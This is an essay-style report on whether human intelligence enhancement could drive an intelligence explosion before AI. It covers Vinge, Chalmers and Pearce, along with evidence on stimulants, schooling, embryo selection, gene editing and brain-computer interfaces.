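Most of the projects Vinge proposed were ordinary software. He wanted chess tournaments to admit mixed teams of people and computers, and users to guide decision-support programs as well as be guided by them. He also suggested treating a group of people on a shared network as a "combination organism". He counted any improvement in people's access to information as some increase over natural intelligence, and he thought the Internet was progressing faster than anything else on his list.

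His comparison with AI is outdated because it assumes that engineers must understand people before they can build a machine with human abilities. Machine learning removed that requirement. Engineers choose a training procedure and supply data, and the system acquires abilities that nobody can fully explain, either in people or in the system. Kurzweil credits new algorithms and big data for AI's successes, from the board game Go to bar exams. By August 2026, a system trained this way was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, while nobody had enhanced a human brain beyond the best unenhanced ones.

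Bostrom pointed out in The Conversation that the brain is a neural network that learns partly through reward, and that engineers have used simplified versions of both ideas in AI. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they start with solutions people had already worked out. Vinge was right that building on human abilities is easier than starting from nothing, but written text turned out to be an easier starting point than the brain.

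Even when a brain has solved a problem, engineers can't necessarily extend its solution. Nobody can yet copy a brain, change one part and run the two versions side by side. Vinge saw this difficulty with implants. He estimated that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but said it would require detailed knowledge of how vision works and an "enormous web of electrodes" placed with great precision. For connections that add to the brain's existing pathways, he suggested placing the electrodes while the brain was still forming in the embryo, and trying this in animals first.

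In Vinge's broad sense, anyone who works with a capable AI system is already an amplified person. One commenter on *SRG 4*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, argued that a team of people with better and better AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first answered that AI alone would have large gaps in its abilities, which people could fill. That is a good defence of the partnership while the gaps exist, but it gets weaker as the AI improves.

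### Chalmers on the biological core

Chalmers discusses brain enhancement when he defends the step from AI to AI+, because it might produce greater-than-human intelligence without anyone first building a human-level machine. He lists genetic, pharmacological, surgical and educational methods. Surgeons might also implant new computational mechanisms that replace or extend parts of the brain. Or people might leave the brain unchanged and put it in a more sophisticated environment. This would create an "extended mind", a term from his 1998 paper with Andy Clark for a mind that includes things outside the head, such as a notebook that someone relies on as memory.

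Chalmers counts a person with a brain implant who is more intelligent than anyone today as AI+, along with a technologically extended mind of the same ability. This follows from two definitions he stipulates. First, he fixes the baseline at current human standards. Without a fixed baseline, each improvement would raise the human level, since enhanced people would still be human, at least at first. Second, he counts a thinking system as artificial if it has nonbiological components, where "biological" means roughly "based on DNA".

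Suppose two sisters are equally intelligent, both well beyond anyone alive today, one because of edited genes and the other because of an implant. Only the sister with the implant clearly counts as AI+, but the argument for an explosion applies equally to both because it depends on what each can design.

Extended minds raise a bigger problem, because Chalmers doesn't specify whether the baseline human has tools. If the baseline is a person without tools, Vinge's scientist with a good workstation may already have been AI+ in 1993, at least on written tests, and AI+ would then be unremarkable. The baseline makes more sense if it includes the tools that people ordinarily use.

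Chalmers agrees that enhanced brains could set off an intelligence explosion, because an enhanced person might find methods of enhancement that ordinary people could not. But he suspects enhancement that keeps a biological core will be "at best a first stage". Biological processing is limited in speed, and the brain's architecture may also limit what it can think. He expects that, beyond some point, systems not based on brains will be faster and more intelligent. People will then either replace the biological core altogether or design wholly new systems.

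The argument about speed is the stronger of the two. Bostrom's 2009 essay gives artificial neurons a millionfold speed advantage over biological ones, and no known drug or gene could close that gap. The architectural limit is more of a guess, since nobody knows how intelligent a brain with a somewhat different layout could be. Neither limit determines how long the biological stage would last or how much enhanced people would achieve during it. But if machine learning produces AI+ first, as now seems likely, enhancement will come too late to start the explosion.

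### Why emulation is not enough

Although a brain emulation has no biological core, Chalmers doubts that emulation alone is an extendible method, because beyond a certain point a better emulation is more accurate but not more intelligent.

For example, suppose a crude emulation of a mathematician makes mistakes she would never make. Better scans and better models of neurons remove those mistakes until the emulation proves theorems as well as she does. After that, greater accuracy only makes it more like her, and it still can't prove theorems that are too hard for her.

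Chalmers suggests three ways emulation could still speed up the path to AI+. Engineers could run emulated brains on faster hardware or in large clusters, modify the brains to increase their intelligence, or study the simulations to learn how thinking works. The first two fit a classification from Bostrom's book. *Superintelligence 5*, another guide from the same reading group, summarises it. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is especially good at tasks they can divide up. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all.

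Faster hardware would make an emulation think faster, and a cluster of emulations might be a collective superintelligence. But Chalmers does not count speed as intelligence, so making an individual emulation more intelligent would require changing the emulated brain itself. This would still be brain enhancement, but experimenting would be much easier than with a biological brain, because an engineer could copy the emulated brain, test the change on the copy and undo it if it failed.

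### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

The philosopher David Pearce disagrees with Chalmers about the biological core. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) describes people who repeatedly edit their own genes and become superintelligent while remaining organic beings. In an overview in *Singularity Hypotheses*, the collection that includes this paper, Eden, Moor and colleagues, including Pearce, treat a singularity of posthumans and a singularity of artificial minds as two very different scenarios.

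Pearce distinguishes two ways of changing genes. One is to change the germline (eggs, sperm or embryos), so that children inherit the changes. Parents would choose gene variants for their children, who would later choose better variants for their own. He expects the gains to build up over "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years", which he considers too slow for a singularity.

The intelligence explosion Pearce describes depends mainly on somatic changes, which alter genes in the body of someone already alive. Adults would change single genes at first, then clusters, and eventually hundreds of genes. Someone whose edits had improved her thinking could use the improvement to choose her next edits. Pearce also imagines people growing new neurons from stem cells and reshaping their skulls to make room for larger brains.

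AI would help at every step. A person would enter data about a planned genetic change, simulate it, adjust the plan and simulate it again. Only a small fraction of people would need to understand the genetic code, because everyone else could use editing tools with simple interfaces. Since better AI would make the editing better, Pearce expects biological humanity to drive the intelligence explosion.

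Pearce's example suggests how difficult the gene editing would be. Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for NR2B, part of a brain receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better, but they also appeared more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person who makes the same change and then adds a variant of another gene, SCN9A, to reduce the pain. He admits that the number of factors to consider would soon grow quickly, though he expects software to help.

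Testing is a harder problem. Pearce acknowledges that randomised trials of radical genetic enhancement would take decades because humans live so long. Well-controlled trials might be impossible, since everyone except identical twins is genetically unique. He expects biohackers, people who experiment on their own biology, to go ahead without official trials.

That would make each round faster, but it would remove much of the feedback the loop needs. Someone who edits ten genes and feels more alert a month later can't tell which edit helped, if any did, or whether one of them will cause a disease in twenty years. Errors would also accumulate. If each round had a 5 percent chance of doing serious harm that nobody noticed in time, the chance of getting through 49 rounds unharmed would be about 8 percent. Many of the genes that shape the brain also act before birth or in childhood, so changing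 them in an adult may not help.

Pearce also has a philosophical reason to expect that machines won't replace biological minds. He considers digital computers "zombies", without conscious experience, and thinks consciousness is fundamental to how organic minds compute. Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious, because he measures intelligence by behaviour. AI systems now do a substantial part of AI research, so either they are conscious or that work doesn't require consciousness. Pearce could reply that they still lack what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence, which includes the whole range of possible experience. Even if he is right, that wouldn't stop unconscious machines from designing better machines.

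### Would Good's argument work for people?

A commenter on *SRG 4* rewrote Good's paragraph, replacing the machine with an "ultraintelligent person", since improving people is also an intellectual activity. Another commenter objected that nobody has time to master every field. A person far more intelligent than von Neumann could perhaps outdo any one specialist after some years of study, but not all of them at once. This objection applies only to a lone genius, since a team of them could divide up the fields as ordinary scientists do.

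One reply compared the ultraintelligent person to an ultraintelligent wasp, which might surpass every other wasp intellectually and still be unable to build a simple computer. The comparison resembles von Neumann's idea of a critical size, below which an automaton can make only things simpler than itself. People can already edit genes and build computers, so they are in a much better position than the wasp, but nobody knows whether they are above the threshold for improving brains.

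According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thinks genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. He is particularly interested in iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would sequence the DNA of a group of embryos, select the most promising, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make the next group. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* traces the current form of the idea to Carl Shulman in 2009. Many generations of selection would take only a fraction of the time a child takes to grow up, but scientists would first need a reliable way to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

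Iterated embryo selection could lead to an intelligence explosion only once the resulting children had grown up and started working in laboratories, where they could improve the methods of enhancement. Until then, the scientists choosing the embryos would be no more intelligent in the tenth round than in the first.

In his book, Bostrom is less hopeful about implants, and he concludes that most of the routes probably lead to machine superintelligence in the end. He therefore treats enhancement as a first step towards it. He wrote in The Conversation that enhancement would not enable people "to keep up with the machines", because the limits of information processing are far higher in machines than in any cortex, even an enhanced one. More intelligent people would make faster progress in computer science, so machines would overtake them sooner.

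### How long does one round take?

Suppose that every round of enhancement makes people 10 percent more intelligent, and that this continues for as long as necessary. This is the proportionality thesis applied to brains, and it is generous to enhancement. A hundredfold increase then takes 49 rounds by any method, so the total time depends only on the length of a round. The lengths below are illustrations:

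| Method | Slowest step | Length of a round | Time for 49 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting or editing embryos | Growing up | 25 years | 1,225 years |
| Drugs or gene editing in adults, with long trials | Clinical testing | 20 years | 980 years |
| A new implant in every round | Surgery, recovery and learning to use the implant | 1 year | 49 years |
| New software for an implant or an emulated brain | Computation | 1 month | About 4 years |

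If each round of improvement takes 25 years, intelligence doubles in about 182 years, but if each round takes a month, it doubles in a little over seven months. Hardly anyone would call the slower case an explosion, even though every generation is more intelligent than its parents and uses its intelligence to improve its children.

More intelligent designers would not speed up the slowest methods much. If a 25-year round consists of two years of design and 23 years of growing up, infinitely fast designers would reduce the total only from 1,225 years to 1,127. Computation is different because better computers shorten its slowest step, as in the speed explosion.

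A much larger gain per round would make up for some of the delay. A hundredfold increase in 50 years would require each of two generations of children to be ten times as intelligent as the one before. Iterated embryo selection makes this less far-fetched by allowing many rounds of selection before each birth. If ten rounds each added 10 percent, every generation of children would be about 2.6 times as intelligent as its parents. A hundredfold increase would then take five generations, or 125 years plus the laboratory time. In practice the gains would probably shrink, because selection can only recombine gene variants that the original embryos carried.

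In his 2009 essay, Bostrom notes that each new copy of an artificial intellect can start with all the knowledge its predecessors accumulated. A child has to learn everything afresh, and may have to learn more in each generation as knowledge grows. Forethought puts the time to train a new leading AI model at about three months. At that rate, machines could go through a hundred rounds of improvement in one 25-year human generation.

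The way to speed up drugs and gene editing in adults is to shorten testing. Pearce hopes to do much of it in simulations, and Kurzweil reports that neural networks have already begun to make medical discoveries by simulating biology. If simulations could replace trials completely, these methods would move from the second row of the table towards the last. But researchers would first have to show that a simulation correctly predicts how a change affects a living brain over many years, and the first such check would take just as long.

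Implants would also face long delays if engineers followed Vinge's suggestion and put the electrodes into a developing brain. The engineers would have to wait for a child to grow up with each new design, so a round of improvement would take 25 years instead of one.

### One round may be enough

One generation of unusually able researchers might be enough to start an intelligence explosion by building a machine that continues the process. This would take about 25 years, compared with 1,225 years for 49 generations. In a survey cited in Bostrom's 2014 article, leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. A child conceived in 2014 would have about ten years of working life before then.

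Embryo selection now has much less time to start an intelligence explosion before AI could. A child conceived at the end of 2026 will turn 25 in about 2052, more than two decades after Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. Embryo selection could still come first if AI progress stalled or governments stopped it for a generation. Otherwise, only methods that work on adults could contribute in time.

Small enhancements to researchers' brains might not bring an intelligence explosion much closer. If AI research needs another 20 years at its current pace, and every researcher works 10 percent faster from today, it will still take a little over 18 years. Enhancement would matter more if a small gain let people make discoveries they would otherwise never have made, as Chalmers suggested about Turing. But AI tools already make AI research significantly faster, and researchers can use them without having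 surgery or waiting for a clinical trial.

### Joining a loop that machines run

Kurzweil's proposal avoids most of the delays in the table. Once tiny robots have connected a brain to the cloud, engineers can upgrade the virtual neurons there without another operation. Upgrading the artificial part of the mind would then take about as long as upgrading any other software. The biological part would stay much as it was, so nearly all the growth would come from the AI.

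This could work well for the person who receives the extra abilities, but it makes it harder for them to help design the next round. Suppose machines produce a new design every month, and a connected person needs a week to understand and approve each one. The approval lengthens each round by about a quarter. If the machines later need only a day per design, the same approval lengthens each round from one day to eight, and a competitor who skips it moves eight times as fast. To cut the week to under two hours, the person would have to understand designs a hundred times faster. Biological neurons can't run that fast, so the AI would have to do most of the understanding, or the person would have to replace the biological core, as Chalmers expects.

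## How much can drugs, training and genetic selection raise human intelligence?

Researchers who measure enhancement report changes in test scores, and for intelligence as a whole they mostly use IQ. Psychologists scale IQ tests so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, is 15 points. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Because IQ ranks people against each other, the earlier figure of a 10 percent gain per round, which was only an illustration, cannot be converted into IQ points.

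Apart from several extra years of school, no method now in use has a measured or credibly projected effect of more than about seven IQ points. The larger estimates are for methods that nobody has yet tried on people.

### Stimulants and brain stimulation

Healthy people who take prescription drugs to think better often choose methylphenidate or modafinil, which doctors prescribe for sleep disorders. According to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, Repantis and colleagues pooled randomised controlled trials of methylphenidate and found some effect on memory but no significant improvement in attention or executive function (roughly, planning and self-control). A 2015 review, *Pills or Push-Ups?*, cites a memory effect of 1.4 standard deviations from their work. That would be 21 points on an IQ test, but memory is only one part of what IQ tests measure.

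Individual trials have found much less. In *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, the drug improved participants' wellbeing but had no effect on their cognition at any dose tested. Many of them had nearly perfect scores on the attention tests, which may have hidden a benefit. In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, a placebo-controlled pilot study in men, methylphenidate reduced fatigue and helped the men remember material a day after learning it, caffeine helped them sustain attention, and modafinil had no significant effect on any test. The 2015 review concluded that drugs were no more effective than computer training, exercise or sleep.

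Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a task that is more like real problem-solving. In a knapsack problem, the solver looks for the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. With 20 items there are about a million possible sets, too many to check by hand. The participants took methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine (another stimulant) or a placebo. On the drugs they spent more time and made more moves, but chose less valuable sets than on the placebo. They still found the best set about half the time, so most of the loss presumably came from worse answers when they missed it.

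People whose effort was more productive than average on the placebo also tended to fall below average on the drugs, and the other way round. Chance alone would pull extreme performers back towards the average on a second test, but not past it. Bowman and colleagues attribute the reversal to people searching more randomly for solutions on the drugs. Research is more like a knapsack problem than a memory test, so a drug that makes people work harder but less systematically may be of little use to a scientist.

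Stimulating the brain from outside can also involve a trade-off. In transcranial direct current stimulation, electrodes on the scalp pass a weak current through part of the brain. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh on learning numbers. Stimulating one area helped people learn the material but made their use of it less automatic, while stimulating another had the opposite effects.

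*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) gives a general reason to expect such drawbacks, known as Algernon's law. If evolution could have made a change to the human brain but didn't, the change probably would not have helped people leave more descendants. So an easy change that raises intelligence is likely to have a drawback. But the drawback may no longer matter. For example, a brain that burned more energy would hardly be a burden now, though it would have been a serious one when food was scarce. Deliberate selection can also be much stronger than natural selection was.

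### School and brain training

Schooling has the best evidence of any method for raising intelligence. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* cites a meta-analysis in which each additional year of education raised IQ by about one to five points, based on 142 effect sizes from 42 data sets with over 600,000 participants. The paper's own analysis, which used genetic variants associated with longer schooling as a natural experiment, found a gain equivalent to about 2.4 points a year.

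The size of the effect depends on the kind of study. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the meta-analysis's three estimates:

- Starting school a year earlier adds 5.23 points. These studies compare children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but have had different amounts of schooling.
- An extra year of basic education adds 2.06 points.
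- An extra year of higher education adds 1.20 points.

The last figure is the least reliable. Matching people on an earlier intelligence test is imperfect because every test contains some error. Among people with equal scores, those who go on to university were probably a little more able already, so they will appear to have gained from university even if they did not.

A Norwegian reform provides stronger evidence. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven to nine years, with different areas making the change at different times in an essentially random order. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that each extra year of school added 3.7 IQ points on average among over 100,000 men tested for military service at 19. It remains unclear whether school raises general intelligence or teaches particular skills that raise test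 scores.

*Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) compared the effects of school and genes in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. Two years of school made more difference to their test scores than the genetic differences that researchers could then measure. More schooling could turn many more people into capable AI researchers, but it would probably do little for the best ones, because AI researchers typically already have about twenty years of education.

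Brain training consists of computer exercises in memory, attention or reasoning. People reliably get better at the exercises and at very similar tasks. Training raises intelligence only if the improvement also transfers to different tasks, and evidence for that is weak. For example, someone who learns to repeat longer strings of digits may have learned a trick for grouping digits, which wouldn't help them prove a theorem. Benson-Tilsen dismisses both brain training and drugs as "weaksauce".

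### How embryo selection works

Genetic selection doesn't change anybody's brain. It changes which of a couple's possible children is born. The procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test scores and estimate the tiny average difference that goes with each genetic variant. Adding up these differences for one person gives a polygenic score.
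2. A couple has IVF (in vitro fertilisation), which may produce as many as ten embryos.
3. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and calculates its polygenic score.
4. The doctor transfers the embryo with the highest score.

Selection can work because siblings differ. Each child inherits a random half of each parent's variants, so some embryos get more of the helpful ones. The average gain is approximately:

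gain = 15 × √(R²/2) × M

R² is the share of the differences in IQ that the score accounts for. The formula divides it by two because the genetic variation among siblings is half that in the whole population. M is how many standard deviations the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

Suppose R² is 0.10 and the couple has ten embryos. The square root of 0.05 is about 0.224, so the embryos' predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 15 × 0.224, or about 3.4 points. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 5.2 points. One to three extra years of school might add a similar amount.

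Selecting from more embryos and using a more predictive genetic score both increase the gain, but with diminishing returns. Going from ten embryos to twenty adds only 1.1 IQ points, and a score has to explain four times as much of the variation in intelligence to double the gain.

Real gains would be smaller, because ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number and the best one may not lead to a birth. If the parents then use the second best, their expected gain drops from 5.2 points to about 3.4. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* notes that estimates for disease also assume a best case.

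The score may also be less accurate for embryos than for the adults on whom researchers tested it. Some variants are more common in families that give their children advantages, so they predict IQ without affecting it. These variants don't help parents choose between sibling embryos, which would grow up in the same family. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* adds that the link between a score and a trait can change if the environment changes as the child grows up. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that scores also work poorly for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the training data, most of whom are of European descent.

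Parents may not want the highest possible IQ if choosing it worsens other traits. Selecting for one trait can change others that share some of the same genes. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, from diyhpl.us, Jonathan Anomaly discusses why most parents don't simply pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Any weight they give to health or personality reduces the expected gain in intelligence.

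### Why estimates range from three points to fourteen

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. Five years later, Karavani and colleagues calculated the gain from the scores then available and checked their theory against data from large families. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), they got about 2.5 IQ points from choosing among five embryos and about 3 from choosing among ten, which is roughly what the formula gives if R² is 0.04.

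Companies now advertise much larger gains. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reported on Herasight, which screens embryos for traits that include IQ. Its competitor Nucleus Genomics began selling embryo scores in 2025. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* gives the price as $5,999. In September 2026, Nucleus announced that its new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points".

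That figure is the expected difference between the best and the worst of ten embryos. Without the test, a couple would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the benefit is only half as large. The company's own white paper gives a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos and 5 from five. The company estimates that the score explains about 19 percent of the differences in ability between siblings. With an R² of 0.19, the formula gives 7.1 and 5.4 points, so Nucleus and its critics agree on the arithmetic but disagree about the quality of the score.

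The geneticist Sasha Gusev is less optimistic in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. He used the best available estimate from a large study of siblings, which implies that even a perfect genetic score based on common variants could explain only 14% of the variance in IQ. The score he considered current explained 4.9%. At the 14% ceiling, selecting from ten embryos would gain about 6 IQ points, and he notes that a person's IQ score changes by 8 points on average between two tests a month apart. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the ceiling for common variants above 33%, which would allow a gain of 9 points.

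| R² | Basis | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.049 | Current score, according to Gusev | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 0.10 | Worked example | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 0.14 | Gusev's ceiling | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 0.19 | Nucleus's claim | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 0.33 | Ceiling in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |

Nucleus claims a higher R² than Gusev's ceiling partly because it adjusts for measurement error. It tested the score against a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning from UK Biobank, a large health study. A short test is a noisy measure of ability, so the score predicts ability better than it predicts the test result. The adjustment is reasonable if parents care about ability, but it makes the claimed R² depend on how unreliable the test is.

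A week before the announcement, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service could accurately identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog's objection holds even if the company's figures are right. If scores and intelligence follow bell curves, a score that explains 19 percent of the differences in intelligence between siblings would pick the more intelligent of two siblings about 64 percent of the time. Finding the most intelligent of ten is harder. Selecting embryos by such a score can raise average intelligence even though the score is a poor guide to any one child. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening in the clinic.

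No one has yet directly tested how much embryo selection raises IQ. According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, the first baby from polygenic selection was announced in 2021, and the company involved was predicting health rather than intelligence. All the IQ figures are projections from data on adults whose parents did not select embryos.

### Selecting more than once

Shulman and Bostrom thought that large effects could build up over many generations, and that iterated embryo selection, which uses eggs and sperm made from stem cells, could bring very large changes sooner. If the genetic predictor had an R² of 0.10 and each round used ten embryos, ten rounds would in theory add 52 IQ points.

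A post on the EA Forum also puts the theoretical gain at several standard deviations. The real gain would be lower, partly because the genetic score becomes less accurate as the embryos' DNA grows less like that of the people who supplied the data. The median forecaster on Metaculus expected the first birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm by 2033. One healthy child born this way would still be far short of ten successful rounds of selection in a row.

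### Editing embryos

Gene editing could in principle add variants that neither parent has. A single edit might be enough for a disease caused by one faulty gene, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. Researchers often know only that a variant they have identified lies near the one that causes the effect.

For example, if every correct edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 15 points would take 75 edits. If each edit had a 1 percent chance of causing serious damage, the chance that at least one of the 75 would do so would be about 53 percent.

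The state of the art in 2026 is editing a human embryo's genome in two places. In June, Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* described how Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University did this in embryos that they did not intend for pregnancy. They used base editing, which cuts only one of the two strands of DNA and is more precise than earlier methods.

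Some embryos became mosaics, in which different cells carry different changes. Egli said in AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) that this makes outcomes impossible to predict and rules out meaningful clinical use for now. The embryos stopped developing with high doses of some editors.

Some investors are backing companies in this field despite these problems. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three startups that had considered editing embryos for use in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, one of whom has since started another company in the field.

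Governments are regulating heritable genome editing at different speeds. Japan had banned pregnancies from edited embryos but set no penalty. In July 2026 it passed a law that adds criminal penalties from July 2027 and still permits supervised basic research, according to UA.News' *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному*. South Africa is still deciding. Its research ethics council withdrew the section on heritable editing from its 2024 guidelines after criticism, and a public consultation began in October 2026, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). Many countries allow treatments that edit cells in a patient's body without affecting their descendants, and some of these treatments are already approved.

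### What it would take to make geniuses

Benson-Tilsen's survey starts from the goal of having many people with IQs of about 205, seven standard deviations above average. He thinks only such people could handle the arrival of advanced AI. On a bell curve, about one person in a trillion would be that intelligent. He labels the numbers in his summary table as made up, so the survey is more useful for its account of what each method would require than for those numbers.

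He optimistically estimates that editing the genes in adult brains could raise intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. It is hard to get the editing machinery into enough brain cells, the machinery damages DNA, and for many genes the edits would come too late. Another idea is to find signalling molecules that would restore a childlike ability to learn, though he hasn't looked into it enough to know whether it makes sense. A third is to transplant more than a hundred million neurons, but nobody knows how to grow good ones or whether they would connect usefully with the rest of the brain.

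Benson-Tilsen prefers what he calls germline engineering, making a baby from a cell with many genetic variants that favour a high IQ. A laboratory might edit stem cells, select whole chromosomes, or select repeatedly among cells that have gone through meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm. He calculates that this could yield a genome whose polygenic score is ten standard deviations above average. Since existing scores explain more than 12 percent of the variation in IQ, he expects IQ to rise by at least a third as many standard deviations, or about 50 points.

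This calculation depends on the score's accuracy as much as embryo selection does. With Gusev's figure of 0.049, the same genome would add about 33 points instead of 50. Even with Benson-Tilsen's figures, a child of average parents would get less than halfway to his target. Reaching it would require a genome with a score about 21 standard deviations above average, unless the scores became more accurate or the parents were already exceptional.

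Biology may be a bigger obstacle. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that control which genes are active in the embryo, and a lab-grown cell doesn't have the right ones. Benson-Tilsen calls this the main bottleneck and an unsolved problem. In a later post, *SFF's HSEE grant round*, he still favours genetic methods but concedes they help only future children and are harder to improve by trial and error.

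### Beyond the human range

An intelligence explosion among enhanced people would need minds outside the existing human range, and no measured enhancement has produced such a mind. If every child in a generation gained seven IQ points, as Nucleus projects from selecting among ten embryos, and the spread of scores stayed the same, the share of people with an IQ above 160 would rise from about 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 4,900. Having more than six times as many people at that level could speed up science a great deal, but it would not take anyone far beyond the present range.

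A selected child of two exceptional parents might be a few points more intelligent than anyone before. It would be very hard to tell, because too few people are at the top of the scale to calibrate a test.

Probably nobody has ever reached Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations above average, since only about a hundred billion people have ever lived. Selection could conceivably reach it, because breeders have taken other traits far outside their original range. Modern meat chickens are several times as heavy as chickens of the same age were in the 1950s. But the breeders weighed each generation before they bred the next, and they could see when the birds' legs and hearts began to fail. Selection in a laboratory dish would save time by skipping that check, so the first evidence of whether the genetic score still predicted intelligence in such unusual genomes would come from a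 child born with one.

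## Can brain implants, brain emulation or AI tools make people superhumanly intelligent?

Devices work on adults, so they avoid the longest delay in genetic enhancement, which is waiting for a child to grow up. But no implant trial has yet shown a healthy person becoming better at thinking, and nobody has emulated a human brain. AI tools already add far more to what people can do, although people may contribute less to the combined result as the tools improve.

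### How a brain-computer interface works

A brain-computer interface records electrical activity in the brain, infers what the person is trying to do, and passes the result to a computer. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe one of the most advanced systems. They built it for a man with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) identifies him as Casey Harrell. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech, and the system turns their signals into words in four steps:

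1. Harrell tries to speak, and the electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts this activity into probabilities for phonemes, the sounds that make up English words.
3. A language model finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000.
4. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic copy of his earlier voice can read them aloud.

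The implant detects attempts to move the mouth and face, so it does not read thoughts in general. Some of its accuracy comes from the language model, which favours words that usually occur together. Decoding errors can produce very strange sentences. One that Harrell rated "mostly correct" read "very decision because you will see so many jokes".

Neuralink, the implant company that Elon Musk co-founded, uses a surgical robot to insert flexible threads into the brain. Users first move a cursor by trying to move a hand. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), after a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want it.

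Writing into the brain means stimulating neurons so that the person perceives something. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites an experiment in which artificial touch signals improved a person's control of a robotic arm. Speech implants do not yet give the user feedback by stimulation, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*. Anything the computer works out therefore has to reach the user through the eyes and ears, as it does for everyone else.

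### How fast the implants are

Researchers measure the speed of these devices in words per minute or bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so choosing one of 1,024 equally likely squares on a screen conveys ten bits. A keystroke of English text conveys much less because English is predictable. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate about one bit per character. At five characters to a word, an advanced typist producing 120 words per minute conveys 10 bits per second.

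Harrell used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, without researchers present, and averaged 56 words per minute. He rated 92 percent of his 183,060 sentences as at least mostly correct, counting those he had corrected himself. Two earlier speech implants were faster but got about a quarter of the words wrong.

Typing with an implant is slower. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a system that decodes attempted finger movements on an ordinary keyboard layout. One of its two users reached 22 words per minute with 1.6 percent of words wrong. Neuralink's users have reached 40 words per minute by assigning ten letters to ten imagined fingers.

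Synchron, another company, avoids open brain surgery by threading its electrodes into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. By 2025 it had implanted them in ten people in its trials. In results from 2021, its first two users typed about 14 and 20 characters a minute, using an eye tracker to steer the cursor.

| Method | Users tested | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
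| Synchron, clicks plus eye tracking | 2 | 3 to 4 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Typing by attempted finger movements | 2 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, imagined fingers | Not stated | Up to 40 | 3.3 |
| Harrell's speech implant | 1 | 56 | 4.7 |
| Two earlier speech implants | 1 each | 62 and 78, with many errors | Below 5.2 and 6.5 |
| Healthy person narrating | – | 160 | 13 |

Neuralink's best results are for moving a cursor. The company says that healthy people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, and that one participant passed 10 in his first week. The Russian-language site iXBT reported that in October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32, which the company said was faster than most able-bodied people. By comparison, Harrell reached 2.9 when moving a cursor.

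This is the closest any implant has come to a superhuman result, but a record is not directly comparable with an average. Cursor figures also look better than text figures because a test with equally likely targets gives full credit for every selection. Above all, the record is for pointing, and being able to point slightly faster than a person with a mouse doesn't make someone better at deciding what to select.

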